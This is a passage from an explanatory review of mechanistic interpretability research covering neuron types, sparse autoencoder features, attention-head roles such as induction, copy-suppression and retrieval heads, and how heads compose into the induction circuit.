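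Oddly, suppression neurons tend to be active when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. A neuron that lowers the probability of years, for instance, is most active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and that they weaken a prediction that earlier neurons have made too strongly.

Other neurons act through attention heads. Heads often give most of their attention to the first token of a text. In a typical GPT-2 medium head, that token's contribution is about 19 times smaller than the average for other tokens, so a head that attends mostly to it is nearly switched off. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that increase particular heads' attention to the first token. When they removed one such neuron's contribution to a head in the next layer, the head attended less to that token and its output grew.

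Entropy neurons are stranger, since they have large output weights but almost no direct effect on any logit. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how they affect the prediction. Before the final matrix reads the residual stream, the model rescales the stream by dividing it by its standard deviation $\sigma$. Entropy neurons write along a direction $n$ that the final matrix almost ignores, $W_U n \approx 0$. Ignoring constant terms, adding an amount $a$ of this direction to the stream $x$ gives

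$$\text{logits} = \frac{W_U (x + a\,n)}{\sigma'} \approx \frac{W_U x}{\sigma'}, \qquad \sigma' > \sigma$$

The order of the tokens stays the same, but all the logits shrink and the model becomes less confident. If two tokens have logits of 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 88 per cent. Halving both logits reduces this to 73 per cent.

To check this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed neurons at their average activity, first letting $\sigma$ change and then holding it constant. Holding $\sigma$ constant made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. For six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, it removed much of the effect of fixing them, in some cases most of it. They found such neurons in several model families, up to LLaMA2 7B.

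One entropy neuron in GPT-2 small becomes more active when a passage repeats and the model can continue it with great confidence. Holding the neuron at its activation level from the first occurrence lowered the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, by up to 70 per cent. The neuron seems to work as a hedge, slightly increasing the model's loss when its prediction is right and greatly reducing it when the model is confidently wrong.

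Stolfo and colleagues also described token frequency neurons, which move the model's predicted probabilities towards or away from each token's overall frequency. One such neuron in Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens. This moves the predictions towards the overall frequencies because the model, on average, overpredicts common tokens.

### Gated neurons

GPT-2's neurons are of an older type. Models such as Llama and Gemma use gated neurons, which read the stream $x$ in two directions and multiply the results:

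$$\text{output} = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{out}}$$

Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for small negative inputs. The product makes it easier for a neuron to compute AND, because it is near zero whenever either reading is near zero, so the neuron doesn't need a precisely set threshold. The neuron's output can also be positive or negative, since the second reading can be negative.

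*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) classifies gated neurons by the cosine between their input and output weight vectors. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The paper treats vectors with a cosine between −0.5 and 0.5 as unrelated.

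| Output compared with $w_{\text{in}}$ | Output related to the gate | Output unrelated to the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Unrelated | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron strengthens something already present, much like the copying neuron described earlier with a positive $c$, and a depletion neuron weakens it. The conditional versions do this only when the gate's condition holds. For example, a conditional enrichment neuron might strengthen the prediction "review" only when the model predicts a verb.

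In all 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, conditional enrichment dominates the early-middle layers, and the last layers tend towards depletion. But in GPT-2, depletion neurons are mostly in the early layers, so at least this part of the catalogue depends on the type of neuron.

The method gives every neuron a class, but many of the classes are not very informative. In Llama-3.2-3B, three quarters of neurons are orthogonal output neurons, which write something unrelated to what they read. Even this label is unreliable, because these neurons don't form a separate cluster around zero, and many lean towards enrichment or depletion without reaching the cut-off. The six classes therefore look more like divisions of a continuum than natural kinds.

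A neuron's weights alone are not enough to predict its behaviour either. One neuron in OLMo-7B has the weights of a depletion neuron for the word "again" but strengthens "again" in some contexts, because the Swish activation function dips below zero for negative inputs. A "conditional" neuron may also have no separate condition, because two perpendicular input directions can both detect the same concept. For example, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of about 0.7 with $(1, 1)$, so a neuron that reads both may be detecting $(1, 1)$ twice. Gerstner and Schütze think this repetition makes detection more precise. They had not yet run ablations to test whether the neurons in each class do what the class's name implies.

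### Neurons or learned features

All these catalogues classify individual neurons, but most neurons fit none of the clear families. Sparse autoencoders seemed likely to provide a better unit. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compares 100 random autoencoder features with 100 random MLP neurons in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and finds the features significantly easier to interpret on average. The features also responded more specifically to what they appeared to represent, while the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

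A catalogue needs units that are canonical as well as readable. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether autoencoders could supply canonical units, which they define as a set that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 features.

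Inserting features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one tests whether the smaller one is complete. If an inserted feature duplicates what the smaller dictionary already has, the autoencoder adds the same information twice and reconstructs the model's activations less accurately. If the reconstruction improves, the feature is new. In one comparison, 657 features in a dictionary of 1,536 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Smaller dictionaries therefore miss some information rather than just describing it more coarsely.

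Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem, because the penalty on activity favours features that combine simpler ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and each shape, uses two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, uses only one, so training favours it even though "blue square" is not a basic unit.

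To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a large one. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 features, a language model that saw only descriptions of the parts picked the original feature out of five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The decomposition is incomplete, since the second autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, but it still casts doubt on the idea that the features of a large dictionary are atomic. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist.

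*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Earlier comparisons used the output of the MLP block, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together. The architecture encourages features to line up with individual neuron activations, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, but not with the individual numbers in the block's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, using the activations instead of the output made circuits for subject-verb agreement about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's influence closed the rest of the gap with autoencoder features.

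The result was the hundred-neuron circuit for verb agreement mentioned earlier, and about 200 neurons gave almost perfect scores. The test sentences followed four templates, from "The parents are" to sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb, so this shows that neurons work for a narrow and regular task. Arora and colleagues got further evidence from questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method picked out 257 neurons for this question. They chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Changing the activity of five of the groups changed the answer. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting one neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

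These results are consistent with the finding that random neurons are hard to interpret. A few hundred neurons can produce a behaviour without each having a clear meaning, and Arora and colleagues concede that their circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily. They selected the 23 neurons partly because the descriptions made sense, and descriptions of randomly chosen neurons might not.

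Neurons and learned features also overlap more than the dispute suggests. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", closely aligned with the model's own neurons. The other features are more likely to change when researchers retrain the transcoder. Learned features still score higher than neurons on standard tests of interpretability, but there may be a trade-off, because the features that reproduce best often duplicate existing neurons.

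A catalogue of micro-circuits therefore has no fixed number of entries, and the boundaries between entries aren't fixed either. "Blue square" can be one entry or two depending on the size of the dictionary, and changing the unit from neurons to features can turn one entry into several. An entry is only usable if it names the model, the layer and the unit, and for learned features the dictionary too. The operations depend less on these choices, since the arithmetic for AND, OR and inhibition is the same whether the inputs are neurons or learned features. Roles such as suppressing a set of tokens or lowering confidence also depend less on them, because researchers can define a role by its measurable effect on the output and look for it in a new model without first matching neurons one by one.

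## Attention heads and the roles they are sorted into

An attention head is a larger unit than a neuron, but researchers have found it easier to assign roles to heads than to neurons. They can study where a head attends separately from what it writes, and for many roles they can compute a score for every head in a model. However, a head can score highly for a role that accounts for only part of what it does.

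### Reading a head from its weights

In GPT-2 small, $W_{QK}$ is a table of 768 by 768 numbers, but it is the product of two matrices that meet in only 64 dimensions. Singular value decomposition therefore splits it into at most 64 terms:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{k} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each term describes one kind of match. The vector $u_k$ is a pattern in the attending token, $v_k$ is a pattern in the token it might attend to, and $\sigma_k$ is the weight given to the match. The two patterns might be "position 12" and "position 11" in a head that attends by position, or "verb" and "possible subject" in a head that attends by content. If every $\sigma_k$ is small, all the scores are close to zero and the head spreads its attention almost evenly.

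The same decomposition of $W_{OV}$ pairs each direction the head reads with a direction it writes. The head copies a feature if the two directions agree, suppresses it if they are opposite, and turns it into another feature if they are unrelated. The number $c$ in the earlier condition for copying, $Wd \approx c\,d$, corresponds to an eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $W_{OV}$, which is positive for copying and negative for suppression.

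Directions are hard to name, so researchers often translate the OV circuit into tokens:

$$M = W_U\, W_{OV}\, E$$

Here $W_U$ is the model's final matrix, and each column of $E$ is the vector for one token after the first MLP block has processed it. The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ estimates how much the logit of token $a$ changes when the head attends only to token $b$. A copying head has large positive numbers on the diagonal, and a suppressing head has large negative ones. In a head that counts upwards, the largest number in the "Monday" column is in the "Tuesday" row.

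Elhage and colleagues summarised copying in one number, $\sum \lambda_i / \sum |\lambda_i|$, computed from the eigenvalues of such a token table. This copying score is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. It can mislead, as a table for a vocabulary of two tokens shows:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the score is a perfect 1, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit. Weights are also harder to analyse in large models with MLP blocks, which is the reason *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) gives for defining induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences rather than by their weights.

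### Scoring an attention pattern

The previous-token score is the average attention that tokens give to the token just before them. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$S_{\text{prev}} = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{i=2}^{n} A_{i,\,i-1}$$

The prefix-matching score, also called the induction score, needs a special text: $m$ random tokens followed by the same $m$ tokens again. It measures how much each token in the second copy attends to the token that came after its earlier occurrence:

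$$S_{\text{prefix}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=m+1}^{2m} A_{i,\,i-m+1}$$

The tokens are random so that the head cannot rely on phrases the model learned in training. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, repeat sequences of 50 tokens and average over 1,000 of them, but three tokens are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the text is "cat sky nine cat sky nine" and a head has these attention weights in the second half:

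| Attending token | cat (1) | sky (2) | nine (3) | cat (4) | sky (5) | nine (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat (4) | 0.10 | **0.80** | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | – |
| sky (5) | 0.15 | 0.05 | **0.70** | 0.05 | 0.05 | – |
| nine (6) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The head is clearly an induction head. Its prefix-matching score, the average of the bold numbers, is $(0.80 + 0.70 + 0.60)/3 = 0.70$. Over the same three rows, its previous-token score is 0.05, and its duplicate-token score, the average attention to the earlier copy of the same token, is $(0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3 \approx 0.07$.

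Half of that small duplicate-token score comes from the second "cat" attending to the first. But the first "cat" is also the first token of the text, and many heads attend to the first token whatever it is, so the score may reflect something other than duplication. None of these three scores involves the OV circuit, so a head can score well by attending to the right token even if it then lowers that token's probability.

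### Previous, duplicate and induction heads

Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, applied tests of this kind to the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The tests identified 11 previous-token heads in layers 2 to 6 and 16 induction heads in layers 5 to 11, with no head in both groups. It makes sense that induction heads tend to be in later layers, because they use information that previous-token heads have already moved.

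Duplicate-token heads attend from a word to its earlier occurrence. The three in Wang and colleagues' name circuit are L0H1, L0H10 and L3H0 (layer and head numbers, counted from 0). Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira repeated the scoring in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) and replaced L0H10 with L0H5, which scored highest.

Balogh proposes that some of these heads have a more general job, which is to test whether a token has appeared before at all. The model for this is the Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. A Bloom filter never misses an item that is in the set, but it sometimes raises a false alarm for one that isn't. With $m$ bits, $k$ hash functions (the rules that decide which bits an item sets) and $n$ stored items, the false-alarm rate is

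$$p \approx \left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^k$$

which rises towards 1 as the filter fills up.

Balogh wrote 100 sentences in three versions: one repeated a word such as "doctor", one used a synonym the second time, and one repeated nothing. Four heads attended to repeated words 51 to 146 times as strongly as the baseline. One of them, L3H0, also fitted the Bloom formula closely as Balogh increased the number of distinct tokens, but the texts grew longer at the same time. When Balogh fixed the length at 200 tokens, L3H0 falsely flagged every new token as a repeat, even when the earlier text contained only five distinct tokens. Ordinary heads used for comparison did the same. Balogh therefore reclassified L3H0 as a "prefix-attention head", which attends to earlier text in general.

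Of the three remaining heads, only L1H11 behaves like a Bloom filter. Its false-alarm rate was 63 per cent with five distinct tokens, 97 per cent with 20 and 100 per cent from 50 onwards. Balogh reports a perfect fit to the formula, but it has two free parameters and only two of the five data points are below 100 per cent, so a good fit was almost guaranteed. The false-alarm rates of L0H1 and L0H5 stayed at or below 4 per cent even with 180 distinct tokens, where a 64-bit Bloom filter's would exceed 94 per cent. Nobody has yet worked out how these two heads keep their rates so low.

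The three heads also rank first, second and fourth among the model's duplicate-token heads, so the study mainly improves the description of known heads rather than adding new ones. For example, it shows that these heads respond to repeated words of all kinds, not just names.

### Copy suppression and succession

Some heads are assigned roles based on what they write. In the name circuit, L10H7 had puzzled researchers because it lowered the score of the right answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that it behaves similarly across ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". L10H7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". In the name task, earlier heads copy the right answer, so L10H7 lowers its logit too.

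Both halves of the head show this in their weights. For 84.7 per cent of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten whose logits fall the most. For 95.7 per cent, a prediction of the token makes the head attend to that same token more than to any other. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how far the model's predictions moved:

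$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{only copy suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{whole head removed}}}$$

Here $D$ is the average KL divergence, which measures how much the new predictions differ from the original ones. The share was 76.9 per cent. Few roles have evidence this strong, because most researchers show that a head does a job without measuring how much of the head's work that job accounts for. It remains unclear what determines how strongly the head suppresses a word in a given context.

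Successor heads map a token in an ordered sequence to the one that follows it. For example, attending to "Monday" raises the logit of "Tuesday". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) tested OV circuits on eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months and letters. A head passes the test for a token if it raises the logit of the next token more than that of any other token in the same sequence. It counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of all the tokens. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

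The heads appear to use ten features, one for each final digit. The feature for 2, for example, is present in "2", "32", "February" and "twelve". Gould and colleagues took the vector for "fifth", subtracted the feature for 5 and added the one for 7, and the head then favoured "eighth". Swapping in the feature for a larger digit worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53 per cent for months. Smaller digits worked much less well, because the head favours higher numbers in general. The edits failed for days and letters, so the ten features are only part of the mechanism.

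### Retrieval and function-vector heads

Other roles come from a task. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence (the "needle") in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle could answer. A head gets credit for a needle token if the model outputs that token while the head attends to it more than to anything else. If $g_h$ is the set of tokens credited to head $h$ and $k$ is the set of needle tokens, then

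$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head credited with nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues set the threshold at an average of 0.1 over about 600 tests, and 3 to 6 per cent of heads passed it. This score only shows that a head attended to the right place at the right time, so the important evidence comes from removing heads. Without the top 50 retrieval heads, every model scored below 50 on the needle test, and removing 50 random heads did much less damage. When only some retrieval heads were missing, a model could report that the needle recommended a sandwich but not the park in which to eat it.

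Function-vector heads carry information about which task a prompt demonstrates. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave models prompts with worked examples, such as words followed by their opposites, and recorded each head's average output $\bar a$. They then shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed any task, and inserted one head's average output into the model's run on the shuffled prompt $\tilde p$. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer $y$:

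$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Adding up the outputs of the ten best heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gave one vector per task. Inserting this vector into prompts with no examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent, counting only questions that the model could answer when given examples.

Induction heads had been the leading explanation for how models learn a task from examples, so Yin and Steinhardt compared them with function-vector heads in 12 models. They took the top 2 per cent of heads for each role. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. The scores for the two roles are still correlated, since function-vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

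This correlation had probably misled earlier researchers. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks given by example. But in models with more than a billion parameters, when Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. Induction heads mattered more for a different measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Earlier researchers had used that measure and called it in-context learning too.

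### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must add up to one, so even when no token is relevant to a head, it must attend to something. Often this is the first token, the near-off switch described earlier, which researchers call an attention sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that this token is convenient because, in a model that cannot attend to later text, its vector never takes in information from other tokens, but every later token can attend to it. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) notes that models without a special start-of-text token also have sinks, so the start-of-text token cannot be the whole cause.

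A small change to softmax would let a head switch off without a sink. If four tokens each have a score of −3, ordinary softmax gives each an attention weight of 0.25. Adding 1 to the denominator reduces the total attention from 1 to

$$\frac{4e^{-3}}{1 + 4e^{-3}} \approx 0.17$$

so the head writes very little.

*Surgery* (2026) finds that the sink's strength varies a lot between heads. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, it is high for the first head in layer 32 and low for the first head in layer 1. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the strongest sink heads are concentrated in redundant parts of the network, although removing the start-of-text token can badly damage a model trained with it. According to *BOS Summary* (2026), recent work suggests that the sink carries global information that affects the output, so it may do more than hold spare attention.

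It is doubtful whether "sink head" names a role. When the models that Wu and colleagues tested failed to find a sentence hidden in a long text and made up an answer, their retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token. A head that looks like a pure sink may have a role that the test texts didn't require.

### Sorting by pattern, operation or cognitive function

Previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads are classes of attention pattern, while copy suppression and succession are operations. Attention patterns are cheaper to measure, but operations say more about a head's effect on the model. The labels can also change when researchers use a broader set of texts or better controls, as five heads in GPT-2 small show:

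| Head | Label in the original name circuit | What later work found |
|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | Duplicate-token | Detects repeated tokens of any kind |
| L0H5 | None | Highest duplicate-token score |
| L0H10 | Duplicate-token | Yamagiwa and colleagues replaced it with L0H5 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | Attends to earlier text in general |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | Copy suppression |

A variant of sorting by operation groups heads by the subject of the words they promote. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) rebuilt each head's output from a small number of vocabulary directions. In the language model Mistral-7B, they found one head for months, another for numbers and another for nationalities. Reversing the output of eight heads selected for country names noticeably reduced accuracy on questions whose answer was a country. Accuracy on other questions fell more slowly,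 and reversing the output of random heads had no significant effect.

In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort attention heads by the mental function each head is supposed to serve. The eight functions are retrieval, knowledge recall, semantic understanding, syntactic understanding, mathematical calculation, logical reasoning, inference and decision-making. They had GPT-4o break reasoning problems into steps and label each step with one function. Human annotators then checked the results, which left 570 questions with 3,402 steps.

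Ma and colleagues had six models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families answer the steps. For each answer, they recorded the output of every head at the five most important tokens. They then trained a small classifier to predict the step's label from these outputs. A head counts as important for a function if its output contributes strongly to the classifier's score for that function. By this measure, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct has 59 important heads for calculation and 139 for inference.

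The researchers tested the labels by scaling the chosen heads down to almost nothing and counting how many answers stayed close to the original. In Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, 8 per cent of retrieval answers did, compared with 85 per cent when random heads were scaled down instead. For decision-making, the figures were 5 and 91 per cent. In Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, however, 80 per cent of calculation answers stayed close to the original when the calculation heads were suppressed, compared with only 70 per cent when random heads were.

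The check on whether a label is specific also gave mixed results. In Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, 38 per cent of recall answers remained when Ma and colleagues suppressed the recall heads, and 33 per cent remained when they suppressed the retrieval heads. By this measure, the retrieval heads matter more for recall than the recall heads do, but COMET, an automatic measure of text similarity, gave the opposite order. At least some of the eight labels therefore seem to mark heads important for answering questions in general.

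The method also fixes its categories in advance. A classifier with eight outputs yields a ranking of heads for each of the eight functions, whether or not the model divides its work that way. If someone added "estimation" as a ninth function, the method would identify estimation heads too. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the functions are predefined, that a real step may need several of them, and that one head may serve more than one.

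Role scores have a milder form of this problem. Labelling the 2 per cent of heads with the highest induction scores as "induction heads" always produces some, even in a model that has none. A fixed threshold is safer, and no head in an untrained copy of GPT-2 small passed Balogh's. But L3H0 passed it in the trained model, and only a further control showed that the label was wrong. A label chosen in advance is best treated as a hypothesis about a head. Researchers studying L10H7 provided a better example of how to test such a hypothesis. They started from a single head, examined its effects on ordinary text and measured how much the proposed role left unexplained.

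A label can be useful even if it leaves out some of what a head does. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used patching to find the heads that matter most for retrieval in a small Qwen model. It kept ordinary attention for those heads and gave the rest linear attention, whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. With seven linear heads for every ordinary one, the model handled long texts as well as a design that chose whole layers and used only three linear layers for every ordinary one.

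### Heads with several roles, and how heads specialise

The successor head that Gould and colleagues studied most closely, L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B, does more than its label describes. On random passages of text, succession accounted for only 38 per cent of the head's benefit to the model's predictions. The head also helped to complete acronyms, copied earlier tokens and promoted numbers greater than a number already in the text. About 29 per cent of its benefit fitted none of these four behaviours.

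The membership-testing heads also affect predictions on sentences without repeated words, but whether this effect shows up depends on the method. When Balogh replaced the outputs of the four original candidates with their averages, the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, rose by 9 per cent on sentences with repeated words and by 13 per cent on sentences without. When the outputs were set to zero instead, perplexity rose by 14 per cent with repeats and barely changed without them, which would have suggested that the heads matter only for repetition. Balogh considers averaging more reliable, for the same reason that Wang and colleagues did.

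Roles also change during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads and lose much of their induction score as their function-vector score rises. They never saw the reverse. They speculate that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more effective function-vector mechanism.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) offers a mathematical theory of how heads come to differ. In its model, each input is a list of random vectors, or tokens, one of which also contains a signal, and the task is to output that vector. The signal is a mixture of a few fixed directions, in proportions that vary between inputs. Head $h$ has one learned vector $k_h$ and gives token $x_\ell$ the score $k_h \cdot x_\ell$. The model averages the outputs of all its heads.

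Training then has two phases. All the heads first move together towards the average signal and remain interchangeable. After a delay that grows with the logarithm of the number of dimensions, they separate and learn the remaining directions one after another, starting with the one that varies most. Sagitova and colleagues connect this with the observation that language models learn which words tend to follow each other before they learn induction.

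The theory also suggests why heads have mixed roles. Each head learned a combination of directions with ordinary softmax, but tended to learn a single direction when attention was normalised across all the heads at once. On images of handwritten digits, ordinary heads likewise blended several digits, while the alternative produced heads for distinct ones. Ordinary softmax also performed worse when the signal could point in opposite directions, because a head that didn't match the input could not switch off and added noise. Adding a constant to the softmax denominator, as in the proposed remedy for sinks, largely solved this.

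If the result carries over to language models, softmax itself causes some of the untidiness in the catalogue of heads, and better scores won't remove it. That is a big assumption, because the model behind the result has a single attention layer and no residual stream, so it cannot contain an induction head that depends on a head in an earlier layer.

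## Algorithms built from several attention heads

The smallest algorithm that spans several attention heads is a pair of heads linked by composition, such as the induction circuit. Elhage and colleagues showed how to measure composition from a model's weights.

### Query, key and value composition

Take a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. Let $t_j$ be the vector for the token at position $j$, and let $u_j$ be what one first-layer head adds at that position:

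$$u_j = \sum_{k \le j} A^{(1)}_{jk}\, W^{(1)}_{OV}\, t_k$$

Ignoring the other first-layer heads, a second-layer head reads $t_j + u_j$, and its attention score has four terms:

$$(t_i + u_i)^\top W^{(2)}_{QK} (t_j + u_j) = t_i^\top W^{(2)}_{QK} t_j + u_i^\top W^{(2)}_{QK} t_j + t_i^\top W^{(2)}_{QK} u_j + u_i^\top W^{(2)}_{QK} u_j$$

The first term compares two tokens directly, which a one-layer model can also do. In the second term, the earlier head has changed the query at position $i$, which is called query composition (Q-composition). In the third, it has changed the key at position $j$, which is called key composition (K-composition). The last term involves both. Value composition (V-composition) changes what the later head moves, adding $W^{(2)}_{OV} u_j$ to its output, without affecting the score.

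The strength of each kind depends on how well the later head's matrices read the directions that the earlier head writes:

$$C_Q = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)\top} W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert_F \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}, \quad C_K = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert_F \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}, \quad C_V = \frac{\lVert W_{OV}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{OV}^{(2)} \rVert_F \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}$$

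The Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the first head writes along a single direction, $C_K$ is 1 when the second head's keys read only that direction and 0 when they read only perpendicular directions. Random matrices also score above zero, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the score expected by chance. A high score shows that the later head can read what the earlier one writes, but patching or ablation is needed to determine whether it does so on real text.

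V-composition is the odd one out, since two heads linked this way behave like one extra head. Its attention pattern is $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$ and its OV matrix is $W^{(2)}_{OV}W^{(1)}_{OV}$. Two previous-token heads, for example, combine into a "virtual head" that attends two tokens back. The number of possible virtual heads grows with the square of the number of layers, so they could matter a great deal in large models. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues took apart, they had little effect. The only strong composition there was K-composition, between one first-layer head that mostly attended to the previous token and several heads in the second layer. (The first version of the figure showing this contained errors from a software bug, and the article now carries a correction.)

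### The induction circuit

Those second-layer heads were induction heads. Suppose the text so far is A B C A, and the model has to predict what comes next.

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds | Match with the query from the last A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Nothing useful, as no token comes before | Weak |
| 2 | B | A marker for "follows A" | Strong |
| 3 | C | A marker for "follows B" | Weak |
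| 4 | A | A marker for "follows C" | Weak |

1. At position 2, the previous-token head attends to position 1 and writes $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, t_1$ into the stream. This is a transformed copy of A, and B's own vector stays in the stream next to it.
2. At position 4, the induction head makes a query from A. Its keys read what the previous-token head wrote, so the score for position $j$ is roughly $t_4^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, t_{j-1}$. The score is high when the token before position $j$ is the same as the current token, which is true only at position 2.
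3. The induction head's OV circuit reads B's own vector at position 2 and raises the logit of B.

The key depends only on A and the value only on B, so the circuit needs no stored link between the two tokens, unlike the one-layer head that had to learn "keep … in mind" from its training data. It can therefore continue a sequence it has never encountered. Elhage and colleagues found that the heads attended to the right places even in random tokens repeated three times. The weights also fit this account, since the matrices for matching and copying tokens both had mostly positive eigenvalues in every induction head. This was a fair test because the researchers had picked out the heads by the strength of their composition, regardless of its sign.

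A different pair of heads can do the same job. There is evidence of a version in GPT-2 where the earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position. The induction head then uses Q-composition to shift that position forward by one and attends there. Both versions complete A B … A with B, but the first works through keys and this one through queries, so "induction circuit" refers to a function that at least two mechanisms can perform.

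### The evidence that induction drives in-context learning

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They studied 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads.

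The most striking evidence came from training. In models with more than one layer, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens grew abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, mostly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct later token about 1.5 times the probability on average. Induction heads appeared in the same window. Models with one layer, which cannot form the two-head circuit, showed neither change. The deeper models also started making mistakes consistent with induction. For example, in the opening of a Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" and then by "Potter", and these models became worse at predicting "Potter".

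Two things that appear together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction easier. They let each head mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number that the head learns, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The change provides the information that normally comes from the previous-token head. One-layer models now learned from context, and two-layer models did so earlier than before.

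Olsson and colleagues' strongest evidence came from ablations of small models. In those without MLPs, the ablations showed that almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. In those with MLPs, the researchers considered the results only suggestive, because MLPs and heads can interact. For their full-scale models, they had no ablations and about 15 training snapshots per model, so the evidence was mainly correlational. Some individual heads in the 13-billion-parameter model passed the induction test on random tokens and also did something more abstract, such as attending to the matching word in a translation. These cases show what such heads can do, but there were only a handful of them.

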